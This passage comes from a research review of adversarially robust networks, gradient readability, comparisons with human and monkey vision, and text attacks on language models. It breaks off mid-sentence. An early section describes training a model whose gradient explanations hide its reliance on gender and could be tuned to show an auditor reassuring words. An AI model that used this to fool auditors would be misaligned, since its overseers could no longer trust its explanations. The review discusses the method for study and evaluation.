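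One version of the facade concentrated the gradient on the first word. In a task of judging whether film reviews were positive, the share of sentences in which the first word had the largest gradient-based importance rose from 8.3 to 99.5 per cent. Accuracy moved only from 92.7 to 92.8 per cent, and the merged models generally gave the same answer as the original for 99 per cent of sentences. Manipulation was less effective on a question-answering model, where the first word ranked highest in 49 per cent of cases.

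SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input, did not help with the film reviews, where the first word still ranked highest 98.3 per cent of the time. With Integrated Gradients, the figure was only 2.8 per cent. This method adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, and the total matches the change in the output. A part of the model that barely affects the output can therefore contribute little to the total, however large its gradients are in places. But the figure rose to 47.8 per cent when Wang and colleagues also trained the original model to have small gradients.

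They then tested whether the method could hide a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, and made it rely on gender by removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data. In the altered version, the first word ranked highest in 97.4 per cent of cases, which drew attention away from any gendered words.

Wang and colleagues made gradients misleading rather than appealing, but the same training could presumably make gradients highlight words that an auditor would like to see. This manipulation requires someone with access to the network who intends to deceive, so it doesn't explain why adversarially trained image classifiers have readable gradients. But because it is possible, readable gradients in a model supplied by someone else are weak evidence about how the model works.

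### Readable images from ordinary networks

An unaltered network without any robust training can also yield recognisable pictures if the search is set up to favour natural-looking ones. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, did this with CLIP, a family of models that measure how well a picture fits a piece of text. They wrote the picture as a sum of layers at many resolutions $r$, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

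$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is the layer at resolution $r$, and $\tanh$ keeps every value in the valid range. The program adjusts all the layers at once to make the picture match a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". At each of 100 steps, it averages over 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies and over three CLIP models.

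The researchers also tested parts of the method separately. When they adjusted the pixels directly, they got the usual noise. With the random copies and several models but only one resolution, some structure appeared. With all the resolutions, the pictures became coherent, and fine and coarse detail had roughly the same balance as in natural photographs. The CLIP models were the same throughout, so the change from noise to volcano came entirely from how the program searched. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had earlier used a similar method to draw recognisable objects with seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

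Fort and Whitaker conclude that ordinary networks contain rich knowledge of what things look like. That seems right, because a sum of layers contains no information about volcanoes, so the information must have come from CLIP. But CLIP also accepts the noise as a volcano, and rates it as fitting the text just as well. The multi-resolution search finds pictures that both CLIP and people accept. This shows that CLIP's concept of a volcano overlaps with the human one, which is a much weaker claim than that the two match.

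Such a search can hide a mismatch between CLIP's concepts and human ones. CLIP tends to favour pictures that spell out the target in letters. Fort and Whitaker suppressed this by steering the picture away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". That is sensible for making pictures, but it removes evidence that CLIP's concept of a volcano also covers the written word "volcano". They also found that some CLIP models worked very badly with the method, for no obvious reason, so good pictures still depend partly on the network.

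### What to check before trusting a readable gradient

The gradient should come from a probability or from the difference between two class outputs, since a shift shared by all class outputs changes neither. The synthesis experiments of Santurkar and colleagues meet this condition because they followed the gradient of the loss. Researchers should also follow the gradient for some distance and check that the output changes as much as the gradient predicts. A ripple or a facade can make the slope steep at a point but has little effect on the output over a longer path.

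To separate the network's effect from the procedure's, researchers need to run the same procedure on an ordinary network of the same design. If that network also gives readable pictures, the procedure is responsible for at least some of the readability. Gaziv and colleagues made this comparison by including an ordinary network among their four. Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet pictures are slightly weaker evidence, because each one started from colours typical of its class.

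To support a claim that readable gradients go with robustness, researchers also need to test the network with attacks designed for its particular defence, especially if that defence uses randomness or voting. They must compare each final image with the original to check that the change is within the limit. They should then judge readability on the images that fooled the network within that limit, since large changes can look meaningful even when small ones don't.

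It also matters whether anyone trained the network to have readable gradients. Ganz and colleagues' networks have readable gradients because the training objective rewarded them, so FAR.AI's warning about training a model to look human-like fully applies.

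## Comparing robust classifiers directly with people and brains

Checks like these show how well a gradient describes its own network, but not whether the network sorts pictures as people do. To test that, researchers have to collect people's judgements of pictures that people and networks could plausibly sort differently.

### Pictures that two models cannot both get right

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed a way to find such pictures. They build a picture that two models confidently classify differently, then show it to people. Whatever a person answers, at least one of the models has failed to predict it. For models A and B and two classes $y_a$ and $y_b$, the simplest form of their score for a picture $x$ is

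$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(y_a\mid x),\;p_B(y_b\mid x)\,\}$$

where $p_A(y_a\mid x)$ is the probability that A gives to the class $y_a$. The score is high only if A is confident of one class and B is confident of the other. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score. Unlike an ordinary attack, the method doesn't assume that the altered picture still shows the original object, because people supply the answer afterwards.

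Golan and colleagues compared nine models that recognise handwritten digits, two of them adversarially trained. Thirty people looked at 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary ones and rated how likely each digit was to be present, with the option of rating every digit at zero. Pictures made with pairs of ordinary classifiers mostly meant nothing to people. When one of the pair had been trained to resist $\ell_2$ changes, traces of digits appeared, and people tended to identify the digits as that network did.

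The robust networks still matched people less well than generative models, which learn what pictures of each digit look like and choose the digit that best accounts for the picture. Images that pitted a generative model against any of the other classifiers almost always showed a recognisable digit, the one the generative model had chosen. For digits, a generative model also predicted people's ratings best. For CIFAR-10, the best predictor was a joint energy model, which learns both to label pictures and to model their distribution. No model fully explained people's ratings on either dataset.

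### Robust ImageNet classifiers and sixty people

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues, including Golan, applied the method to larger photographs and stronger robust networks. Earlier searches for pictures on which two robust networks disagreed had often produced images that nobody could recognise. Those images do reveal a mismatch, but a classifier trained only to tell objects apart has not been trained to reject pictures that contain none. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures that the image generator BigGAN can produce. Their program adjusted BigGAN's random input and the mix of the two target classes, tried 22 candidates in each round, and moved towards those on which the networks disagreed most. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not have affected it.

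The study used two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L, all adversarially trained at 4/255. The target classes were eight ImageNet categories, including lion, golden retriever, container ship and race car. There were three pictures for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people recruited online judged 168 pictures each, so ten people judged each picture. They had no time limit, chose between the two target labels, and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

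The table shows how often different predictors matched an individual participant's choice. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Predictor | Pictures | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | built to split it from another network | 48.6 to 51.3 |
| Each of the four networks | built to split two of the other three | 64.6 to 72.0 |
| 17 further robust networks | all 1,008 | 60.7 to 73.2, average 67.3 |
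| Another participant | all 1,008 | 81.3 on average |
| Majority of the other nine participants | built to split each of the four networks | 85.0 to 86.8 |

The last row is a noise ceiling, an estimate of how well any model could do given how much people disagree. Human uncertainty doesn't explain the low scores in the first row. On pictures that all ten viewers classified the same way, the four networks agreed with them only 45.3 to 54.5 per cent of the time. When participants were certain of their answers, the majority choice of other people predicted those answers about 93 per cent of the time, while the networks predicted them 48.0 to 52.6 per cent of the time. On a further score that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly and the transformers showed no significant match.

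### What a score of fifty per cent means

The four scores in the first row average exactly 50 per cent, as they must. For each picture, two networks disagree about which of two labels applies, so every human answer agrees with one network and contradicts the other. Any four classifiers would give the same average, however close to people they were, as long as the search could find pictures on which they disagreed.

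One network could still have scored high while the others scored low. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose choices followed one network's probabilities, with as much variation as real people show. That network scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent on the pictures aimed at it. The result with real participants therefore shows that none of the four networks was a clearly better guide to human answers than the other three.

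Pictures that made the networks confidently disagree were easy to find, and a first round of 2,688 attempts supplied 991 of the 1,008. They should have been harder to find if the networks had shared most of their category boundaries with people, and therefore with one another. On every picture where people had a clear majority choice, at least one network got that choice wrong, usually not by a narrow margin. On the most controversial picture of each set, the networks gave their target class an average probability of 0.99, counting only the two labels.

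The wider claim about robust classifiers rests on the 17 further networks, which were not used to make the pictures and so had no fixed average. Their agreement was a little over halfway between chance and that of a second person, falling 14 percentage points short of that person (95 per cent confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Among these 17, agreement did not correlate significantly with network size, ordinary accuracy or robust accuracy (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). However, with 17 networks a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, and all of these networks were already robust, so the analysis could have missed a modest link.

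The pictures are also a biased sample. They came from a search for errors by robust ImageNet classifiers, and the further networks are classifiers of the same general kind. Nobody can build a picture to make two particular people disagree, so the study could not reveal any comparable quirks of individual human vision, as Reznik and colleagues acknowledge. The 14-point gap therefore applies to difficult pictures and is weak evidence of how often people and robust networks differ in general. As in the MIT experiments, participants could not answer "neither", though they could say that they were guessing.

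The biggest gap in the study's design is that it included no ordinary network for comparison. Robust classifiers didn't match people, but we can't tell from this study whether robust training brought them closer. The study also covers only networks trained under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the kind that steered people less well in the MIT experiments.

### Benchmark scores and robustness

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested whether networks that resemble biological vision are harder to attack. The study used 118 models from Brain-Score, a library that compares networks with biological vision on 106 benchmarks. The neural benchmarks use recordings from the visual cortex of primates, the behavioural ones use human responses, and the engineering ones measure performance on distorted or unusual pictures. Hoak and colleagues averaged each model's scores within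 each group of benchmarks and attacked the models with AutoAttack.

Average neural scores explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in robust accuracy (a correlation of about 0.36), while engineering scores explained up to 27 per cent. Behavioural scores explained 7.1 per cent, and only for the weakest attack. Under stronger attacks, many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness.

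Some individual benchmarks had much stronger links to robustness, especially those that test texture and shape. Some of these use pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. People nearly always go by the outline, and networks that did so more often tended to be more robust. Others measure how well a network predicts how early visual areas respond to natural textures. These links fit the idea that robust training makes a network rely on larger, more visible features. But relying on outlines is only one part of seeing as people do, and a network that does so may still draw the boundary between cats and dogs differently from people.

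Hoak and colleagues used much weaker attacks than usual because they wanted the scores to spread out. They allowed changes of at most 1/255, a quarter of the limit that Reznik and colleagues' networks were trained for. The correlations therefore describe small differences in robustness better than the large difference that adversarial training makes. The weak overall link may also partly reflect the benchmarks. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) shows that standard brain-alignment tests can't reliably tell apart models with similar scores, and a measure that barely separates models can't correlate strongly with anything.

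### Why agreement among networks is not agreement with people

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares pairs of observers, each a network or a brain, using only the information that helps to separate two categories, such as boats and cars. For each observer, the paper finds the direction in internal activity that best separates pictures of the two. A picture's position along that direction, called its decision variable, measures how boat-like rather than car-like it is for that observer. The paper then correlates these values between two observers across pictures of the same category and corrects for noise. A correlation of one would mean that the same boats are obvious, and the same ones doubtful, for both observers.

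The brain data came from two macaques that looked at 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. The researchers used 100 neurons per animal from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, two late stages of the visual pathway. The two monkeys' decision variables had a correlation of 0.57. The average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29 for 43 ordinary ImageNet networks and 0.27 for nine adversarially trained ones. The ordinary networks had a spread of 0.05, so the difference is too small to show that robust training lowered the correlation, but there is no sign of improvement. The robust networks became similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.69, higher than that between the two monkeys.

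These networks may have converged because they shared training photographs and labels and had similar adversarial training. Their convergence is therefore not clear evidence that they are approaching the right answer, or at least the human one, although researchers sometimes interpret convergence this way. Two networks that have both learned to link horses with blue sky may give the same wrong answer for a horse in a dark stable. A correlation of 0.69 between networks is compatible with one of 0.27 between each network and a brain, because much of what the networks share may be absent from the brain.

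The comparison uses only two monkeys and 200 neurons, and the objects may mean less to monkeys than to people. But strange stimuli are unlikely to explain the result, since the pictures showed ordinary objects against natural backgrounds.

### Metamers

The best evidence that robust training brings networks closer to people comes from experiments that include ordinary networks. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea of a metamer from the study of perception. Metamers are different inputs that a system responds to identically, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. To make one for a network, they recorded its internal activity at some stage for a natural photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until the activity at that stage nearly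 matched. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise the object in the resulting image.

The metamer experiments resemble the matching test of Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, but they also measured what people see. About 20 people per experiment assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Metamers from the late stages of ten ordinary networks often looked like noise, and people categorized them little better than chance, although the networks classified them just as they classified the original photographs. People also had trouble recognizing metamers from networks trained without labels.

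Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable in every visual network that Feather and colleagues tried, whereas training on random changes of the same size did not. Using a search that favours smooth pictures with an ordinary network also helped, but less than adversarial training did, so the search method can explain only part of the improvement. Metamers from the robust networks' late stages were still less recognisable than photographs.

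A network's degree of robustness was a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 visual networks the two had a correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that seemed equally robust, and one had much more recognisable metamers. This comparison is less secure because the other version has a built-in model of the primary visual cortex, and its robustness may have been overestimated. Hoak and colleagues could not run AutoAttack on any of their seven networks with this component, so they excluded them, and they suspected that gradient masking had inflated earlier estimates of these networks' robustness.

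Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers that other networks could recognise were usually recognisable to people too. This is compatible with the evidence from monkeys, where agreement among networks did not bring agreement with brains. A feature peculiar to one network makes its metamers harder for both people and other networks to recognise, so removing that feature helps both. But networks without such peculiarities can still share features that no person has, and showing one network's metamers to another is unlikely to reveal those.

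As with the matching test, passing would not prove that a model's concepts match human ones. Feather and colleagues point out that a system that copied its input would pass perfectly.

### Similarity judgements and hearing

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested whether robust networks judge similarity more like people do. They took two families of image networks, CLIP and DINO, and trained them further so that the internal list of numbers for an attacked picture stayed close to the original network's list for the unaltered one. In the test, a network sees a reference picture and two others, and its choice is the one whose list is more similar to the reference picture's. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched human judgements. The NIGHTS dataset contains synthetic pictures that differ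 in things like pose, colour and number of items, and BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with various distortions.

| Network | NIGHTS, ordinary | NIGHTS, robust | BAPPS, ordinary | BAPPS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 91.1 | 69.1 | 74.1 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 | 90.6 | 68.2 | 74.0 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 74.4 |

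Every robust network beat its ordinary version, although DINO gained less than one point on NIGHTS. People agree with one another about 83 per cent of the time on BAPPS, so the improvement there closes a good part of the gap between the networks and human agreement. None of this training used human similarity judgements, so the gains are good evidence that robustness itself can improve similarity structure.

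When Croce and colleagues trained the networks further on the NIGHTS judgements, the ordinary and robust versions both scored about 94 to 96 per cent on that test. The ordinary networks therefore already contained most of the information that people use, and robust training seems mainly to have given it more weight. The robust CLIP networks were worse at classifying unaltered pictures, so a network's similarity judgements can evidently become more human while it gets worse at applying human labels.

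Croce and colleagues' results are compatible with the monkey study because the two measure different things. Similarity judgements depend on everything visible in a picture, including pose and colour, while decision variable correlation is based only on what separates one category from another. The networks and their training also differed, and one study used human judgements while the other used monkey neurons.

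In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of a network that recognises spoken words. They fitted each version to brain scans of people listening to natural sounds. Both versions predicted the brain's responses to new natural sounds about equally well, and their predictions were nearly the same, so comparing them on natural sounds couldn't distinguish them.

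Skrill and colleagues then synthesised sounds for which the two sets of predictions were as unrelated as possible across the whole auditory cortex, and played them to six new people in a scanner. The robust version's predictions were slightly more accurate than they were for natural sounds, while the ordinary version's accuracy fell almost to zero. Reznik and colleagues cite a fuller 2026 version of this work as evidence that adversarial training can improve the match with biological perception.

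The experiment was a weak test of the robust version. Slight changes in a sound can greatly alter an ordinary network's predictions, so the program could separate the two versions by disrupting the ordinary one alone. This explains why the ordinary version failed so badly, but the failure still counts against it, since the brain did not respond to those changes as the network did. Searching for inputs that separate two robust networks would test both harder, and Reznik and colleagues did this with pictures.

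In vision, robust training doesn't always improve predictions of brain activity. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* found that adversarially training models of human brain scans made them more robust but less accurate at predicting brain activity.

### Near the photographs and far from them

Much of the conflict comes from mixing two comparisons. Feather, Croce and Skrill and their colleagues found that robust networks improve on ordinary ones, while Reznik and colleagues compared robust networks with people and found a large remaining gap. Robust training can bring an improvement and still leave this gap because, as Reznik and colleagues argue, it acts only close to the training photographs, and many category boundaries lie further out.

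Robust training still leaves a network free to draw the line between categories where people would not. Suppose one number describes how dog-like an animal looks, with all the cat photographs at 0 and all the dog photographs at 10. Robust training against changes of up to 1 requires the answer "cat" up to 1 and "dog" from 9 upwards. A network can put its boundary anywhere in between and still be perfectly accurate and robust. Say that people switch from "cat" to "dog" at 7, one network at 3 and another at 5. An animal at 4 is then a controversial stimulus, because the first network classifies it as a dog and the second as a cat. At 6, both networks classify the animal as a dog, but people still see a cat.

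The constrained region is small for real photographs. ImageNet networks usually take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 colour values. Changing every value by 4/255 moves a picture an $\ell_2$ distance of about 6. That is less than five per cent of the typical distance Gaziv and colleagues measured between two photographs.

This also explains why robust networks do better than ordinary ones, since robust training removes some sensitivity to changes that people don't notice. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) supports this local reading. McNeal and Ratan Murty used tiny attacks to probe network models that predict activity in the brain's visual areas. Most of these models were fragile despite their accurate predictions, and only the robust ones responded to small changes along brain-like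 directions.

Feather and colleagues add that robustness covers only one direction of the match between networks and people. A robust network gives the same label to pictures that look the same to people. For its metamers to be recognisable, pictures that are the same to the network must also show people the same object. Adversarial training directly enforces a small part of the first condition and none of the second. This fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that even very robust networks confidently accept a far wider range of images than people would.

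The local account can't be the whole explanation. The MIT group's alterations reached a distance of 30, well beyond the training limit, and still changed what people reported. Metamers start from noise, which is further away still. Robust networks therefore learn something that generalizes beyond the region they were trained on. Perhaps it generalizes best along paths that end at a typical dog or ship, where people and networks agree anyway, and less well between categories, where Reznik and colleagues searched. Nobody has tested that directly. The monkey result needs a slightly different explanation because it used ordinary pictures. Robust training teaches a network to label each photograph correctly, but not to judge which of two boats is the clearer example.

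### Learning what pictures look like

If robust training leaves class boundaries poorly constrained away from the data, another objective might constrain them better. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model the distribution of pictures in each class, as the best models in Golan and colleagues' experiments did. For example, learning what lions look like gives a model some basis for classifying an unusual lion.

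Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested this idea with joint energy models. They used the same design, size and data throughout and changed only the balance between two goals:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_G+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_D$ rewards the right label for each picture, $\mathcal{L}_G$ rewards giving high probability to real pictures, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 in eleven steps. The formula omits a scaling factor that keeps either goal from dominating training. In earlier comparisons, models with different training goals usually also differed in architecture or data.

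They compared the networks with people on six benchmarks, including similarity judgements, how glossy a surface looks, and which parts of a picture people find useful for recognising it. A mixture always matched people best. The best $\alpha$ was about 0.3 for the useful parts of a picture, about 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, and near 0.5 or 0.6 for most of the other benchmarks.

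All six peaks avoided both ends, but this is weak evidence, since it would happen about 30 per cent of the time if each peak fell at random on one of the eleven settings. Their clustering near the middle is more convincing. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, reliance on shape kept rising with $\alpha$, so the intermediate optimum there seems to depend on also taking accuracy into account. Chang Ortega and colleagues also cite 2026 work in which just blurring the input gave ordinary classifiers part of the advantage that others had credited to generative training.

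None of the six benchmarks used controversial stimuli, and it is unknown whether generative training would correct the category boundaries of ImageNet classifiers. If it did, robustness would be a poor way to identify the improved networks, because Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with this kind of mixed training was far easier to attack than their adversarially trained one.

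## What the equivalent test would be for text

All these comparisons used pictures or sounds, which can change by tiny amounts. Text can't, because a language model receives it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. No token lies a tenth of the way from "slow" to "dull", so an attacker has to swap, add or remove whole tokens, and a reader can see every change.

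A text model still has gradients. It looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table and does the rest of its computation on those numbers, so one can calculate how to change them to raise a chosen output. But people can't interpret the resulting direction by looking at it, and adding it to a token's embedding usually gives numbers that match no token in the table. Researchers have to translate the direction back into words, and the method they use affects what they see.

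*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) points out two further obstacles to copying the image method. First, a gradient for one token, like a gradient for one pixel, is not very informative by itself, because meaning depends on the whole sequence. Second, the training objective of Ganz and colleagues needs a separate gradient for every class, which is practical for ten kinds of object but not for a language model that may have hundreds of thousands of possible next tokens.

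The size limit is just as hard to carry over to text. A limit of 8/255 works for pictures because people mostly see the same object before and after the change. For text, one could limit the number of changed words or the distance between embeddings, but neither measures how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "not worth seeing" reverses the verdict, while a paraphrase may change every word and preserve it. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) criticise language researchers for adopting the image definition of robustness, which covers only a narrow range of linguistic phenomena. They propose semantic robustness, which is closer to what people mean by a faithful rewording. It is harder to implement, but they found that it can help with complex language on which conventionally robust models fail.

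In practice, researchers often restrict the kind of edit instead. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that calls a 1940 film very enjoyable. Changing a few names and the year moved a classifier from 100 per cent confidence in "positive" to 80 per cent confidence in "negative". No reader would change their mind about the review because of those edits, so the error is clear. But a model that withstands the permitted kinds of edit may still fail on others.

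### How a gradient ranks replacement words

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "The film was slow" and returns a score that is higher for more positive reviews. To keep the arithmetic small, let each embedding have only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and let the score depend only on the last word:

$$f(a,b)=a+b-\tfrac12 b^2$$

The embedding of "slow" is $(-1,0)$, so the score is $-1$ and the gradient at that point is $(1,1)$. The gradient gives an estimate of what any replacement would do:

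$$f(e_{\text{new}})-f(e_{\text{old}})\approx(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla f(e_{\text{old}})$$

| Replacement for "slow" | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a stray bracket | (0, 3) | +4 | −0.5 |
| good | (2, 0) | +3 | +3 |
| lively | (1, 1) | +3 | +2.5 |
| boring | (−2, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The method is attractive because one calculation ranks every token on the list. But the estimate is accurate only for small moves, and no swap is small. Here it ranks the bracket first, although the bracket lowers the score. Search programs therefore use the ranking only to choose a shortlist, and then try the candidates. Following the gradient a short distance instead, to $(-0.5,0.5)$, raises the score, but the nearest word is still "slow", so converting the result back to text undoes the step.

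Without the curved term, the score would be $a+b$. The bracket would then actually raise the score by 4, more than "good" would, so it would work as an attack despite meaning nothing to a reader. A classifier that ignored $b$ would rank "good" first, then "lively", then the bracket and finally "boring". This ranking is roughly what a perceptually aligned gradient would look like for text, because its top words are ones a person would have chosen for the purpose.

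In real language models, the gradient's ranking of replacements is noisy. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested it on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, using the activity of an internal feature instead of a sentiment score. Of the replacements they tried from the gradient's top 1,024, those that helped were spread almost evenly across the ranks, though the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When they drew candidates from the model's predictions of likely words, many that helped had poor gradient ranks. The gradient particularly undervalued punctuation and formatting.

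An odd shortlist is therefore weak evidence that a model has odd concepts, because the gradient's estimate may be wrong. Image researchers can avoid this problem by making each step small enough for the gradient to stay accurate.

### Vectors that read as the wrong text

One could also let the embeddings vary freely and find the best-matching tokens only at the end. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading those tokens can be. The paper studied continuous prompts, which are short sequences of learned vectors that engineers put before an input, instead of a written instruction, to make a model do a task.

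For five classification tasks, researchers trained continuous prompts to perform the task well while staying close to an unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. In GPT-2 Large, an early language model, most of the learned prompts read almost exactly like the chosen text. On four of the tasks, the word overlap averaged at least 94 per cent, and the prompts lost no more than about 2 per cent of the accuracy of unrestricted prompts. One prompt read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, yet it made the model sort news stories by topic with 89 per cent accuracy. Prompts that read as a correct description of the task did no better than those that read as something irrelevant.

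This happens because infinitely many vectors translate to the same token, and a deep network can respond very differently to two of them. The mismatch reduced accuracy even less in larger models. On film reviews, the loss fell from 1.2 per cent in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.2 per cent in the largest.

Khashabi and colleagues searched for mismatched prompts on purpose, so their figures don't show how often a mismatch arises by chance. They do note that unrestricted prompts also tend to read as irrelevant tokens. They tested only ordinary models. Adversarial training on embeddings, which teaches a model to respond alike to all vectors close to a word, might reduce the mismatch. If it did, that would be a text counterpart of image gradients changing from static to outlines.

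### Three ways an attack text can make sense

If an attacker changes a negative review so that the sentiment classifier calls it positive, the resulting text could make sense to a reader just because it is fluent, even if the reader wouldn't call it positive. For example, "The cinema on Mill Lane opened in 1931" is fluent, but no reader would agree with a classifier that labeled it glowing praise. Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the text a high probability.

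The added words might also relate to the target. A reader of "slow film, smile, prize, sunshine" can guess that the attacker wanted the review classified as positive, but would still conclude that the reviewer found the film slow.

The attack might instead change how a reasonable reader would judge the review. If it produces "The film was slow and I loved every minute", the classifier is right to call the review positive.

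An attack text is equivalent to an image that really shows the new class only if it changes how readers classify the text. Gaziv and colleagues asked people which animal they saw, and their result matters because the answers changed. An attack text that is merely fluent is like a natural-looking photograph of a dog that a network classifies as a cat. One that merely contains words related to the target class is like a picture with whiskers scattered over the grass. It suggests that the model links those words with the target, but the model and the reader still disagree about the text as a whole.

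The properties can also occur separately. "Film slow but me love, wow" is not fluent, but readers would take it as praise. A study that measures only perplexity would count this text as nonsense and the sentence about the cinema as a success. Judgement is harder to measure because it requires readers who don't know the attack's goal. For a jailbreak, they would have to say whether the model should comply with the request as written.

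### Writing prompts that excite a feature

In image synthesis, a program adjusts an image to raise a class score until a picture of that class appears. Khashabi and colleagues doubted that gradients alone could do the same for text. They argued that a search for an input that makes a question-answering model reply "Joe Biden" would probably find text that is neither fluent nor about him. They expected better results from searches with extra constraints.

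Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added such a constraint. Their program looks for a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\,t_{i+1}\big)$$

where $f(t)$ is the output or internal activity to be raised. The sum measures how unexpected each next token is to the language model $m$, and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. The program improves several prompts at once, each with a different $\lambda$, by swapping tokens from gradient-based shortlists. The result is a range of prompts from fluent and weak to garbled and strong.

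Thompson and colleagues searched for twelve-token prompts that would make the model Pythia-12B predict the word "dog" next. They banned "dog" from the prompts because the search otherwise often repeated the target word. A prompt about animals that can startle someone had a perplexity of 91, which is within the normal range for snippets of this length, and made "dog" about 2.6 times as likely as the runner-up. Among prompts that began with "canine", this ratio rose from about 26 to about 100 as perplexity rose from 208 to nearly 19,000 and the other words turned into fragments.

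The text related to dogs at both ends of the range, even where it wasn't fluent. The researchers could easily have tested judgement by asking people to guess the next word, but they relied on perplexity and their own reading.

They also studied a single neuron that responds to words for examples. Besides "for example" and "i.e.", the search found the misspelling "exmaple", the Spanish "ejemplo", and combinations such as "i.e. for example", which activated the neuron more than either part alone. A reader can see that this combination is about examples without thinking it a better way to introduce one. Nearly all the prompts that produced activity above 5 concerned examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activity below that level. The highest activity ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs from different starting points, so an unlucky search could have missed the theme.

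### What raters saw in ADAPT's prompts

Cardoso and colleagues collected human ratings of such prompts. They took features of Gemma 2 2B from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their method, ADAPT, builds prompts from words the model assigns high probability, then improves them with swaps chosen partly by gradient and partly by the model's predictions. It reached higher activity than the standard gradient search on 70 per cent of 486 features.

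Three raters, one of them an author, then judged prompts for 60 features. For each feature, they read an explanation written by the authors, saw the real texts that activated it most, and rated three prompts in random order. One came from ADAPT, one from the standard search, and one from the standard search with a fluency penalty. A score of 1 meant no discernible pattern, and 5 meant an obvious pattern that matched the examples. The raters agreed reasonably well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

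ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than the standard search's. For the standard search, ratings rose with the feature's activation (correlation 0.645), and prompts that activated a feature more than any real text in the dataset were overwhelmingly interpretable. The standard search usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and pieces of words, but people could still find the pattern in it. The fluency penalty barely changed the ratings, and stronger penalties made it harder to activate the feature.

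These ratings mostly measure relevance. The raters already knew what each feature was supposed to detect, and a score of 3 meant the pattern was understandable but not evident from the prompt alone. So someone who saw only the prompt might not have named the feature.

Gemma 2 2B was not a hardened model, so the result contrasts with images, where raising an ordinary classifier's score produces static. One likely reason is that tokens already carry meaning. If a feature responds to a certain word, the search has to include that word and can't spread the same information over thousands of invisible changes. Another likely reason is that a sparse autoencoder tends to pick out features that people can interpret. Related words in an optimised prompt are weaker evidence of robustness than a recognisable object in an optimised picture, because they appear even when the language model isn't hardened.

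Neither experiment can show whether robustness makes optimised prompts clearer, because neither varied the model's robustness. Thompson and colleagues used only Pythia-12B, and Cardoso and colleagues used only Gemma 2 2B. An experiment that did vary robustness would also have to account for the link between activity and clarity. If the search works less well on the hardened model, the prompts it finds may be less clear for that reason alone.

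### Text that should please people

Reward models offer a more direct test, because their target is a human judgement. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. It gives each answer $y$ a score $R(y)$, and the usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

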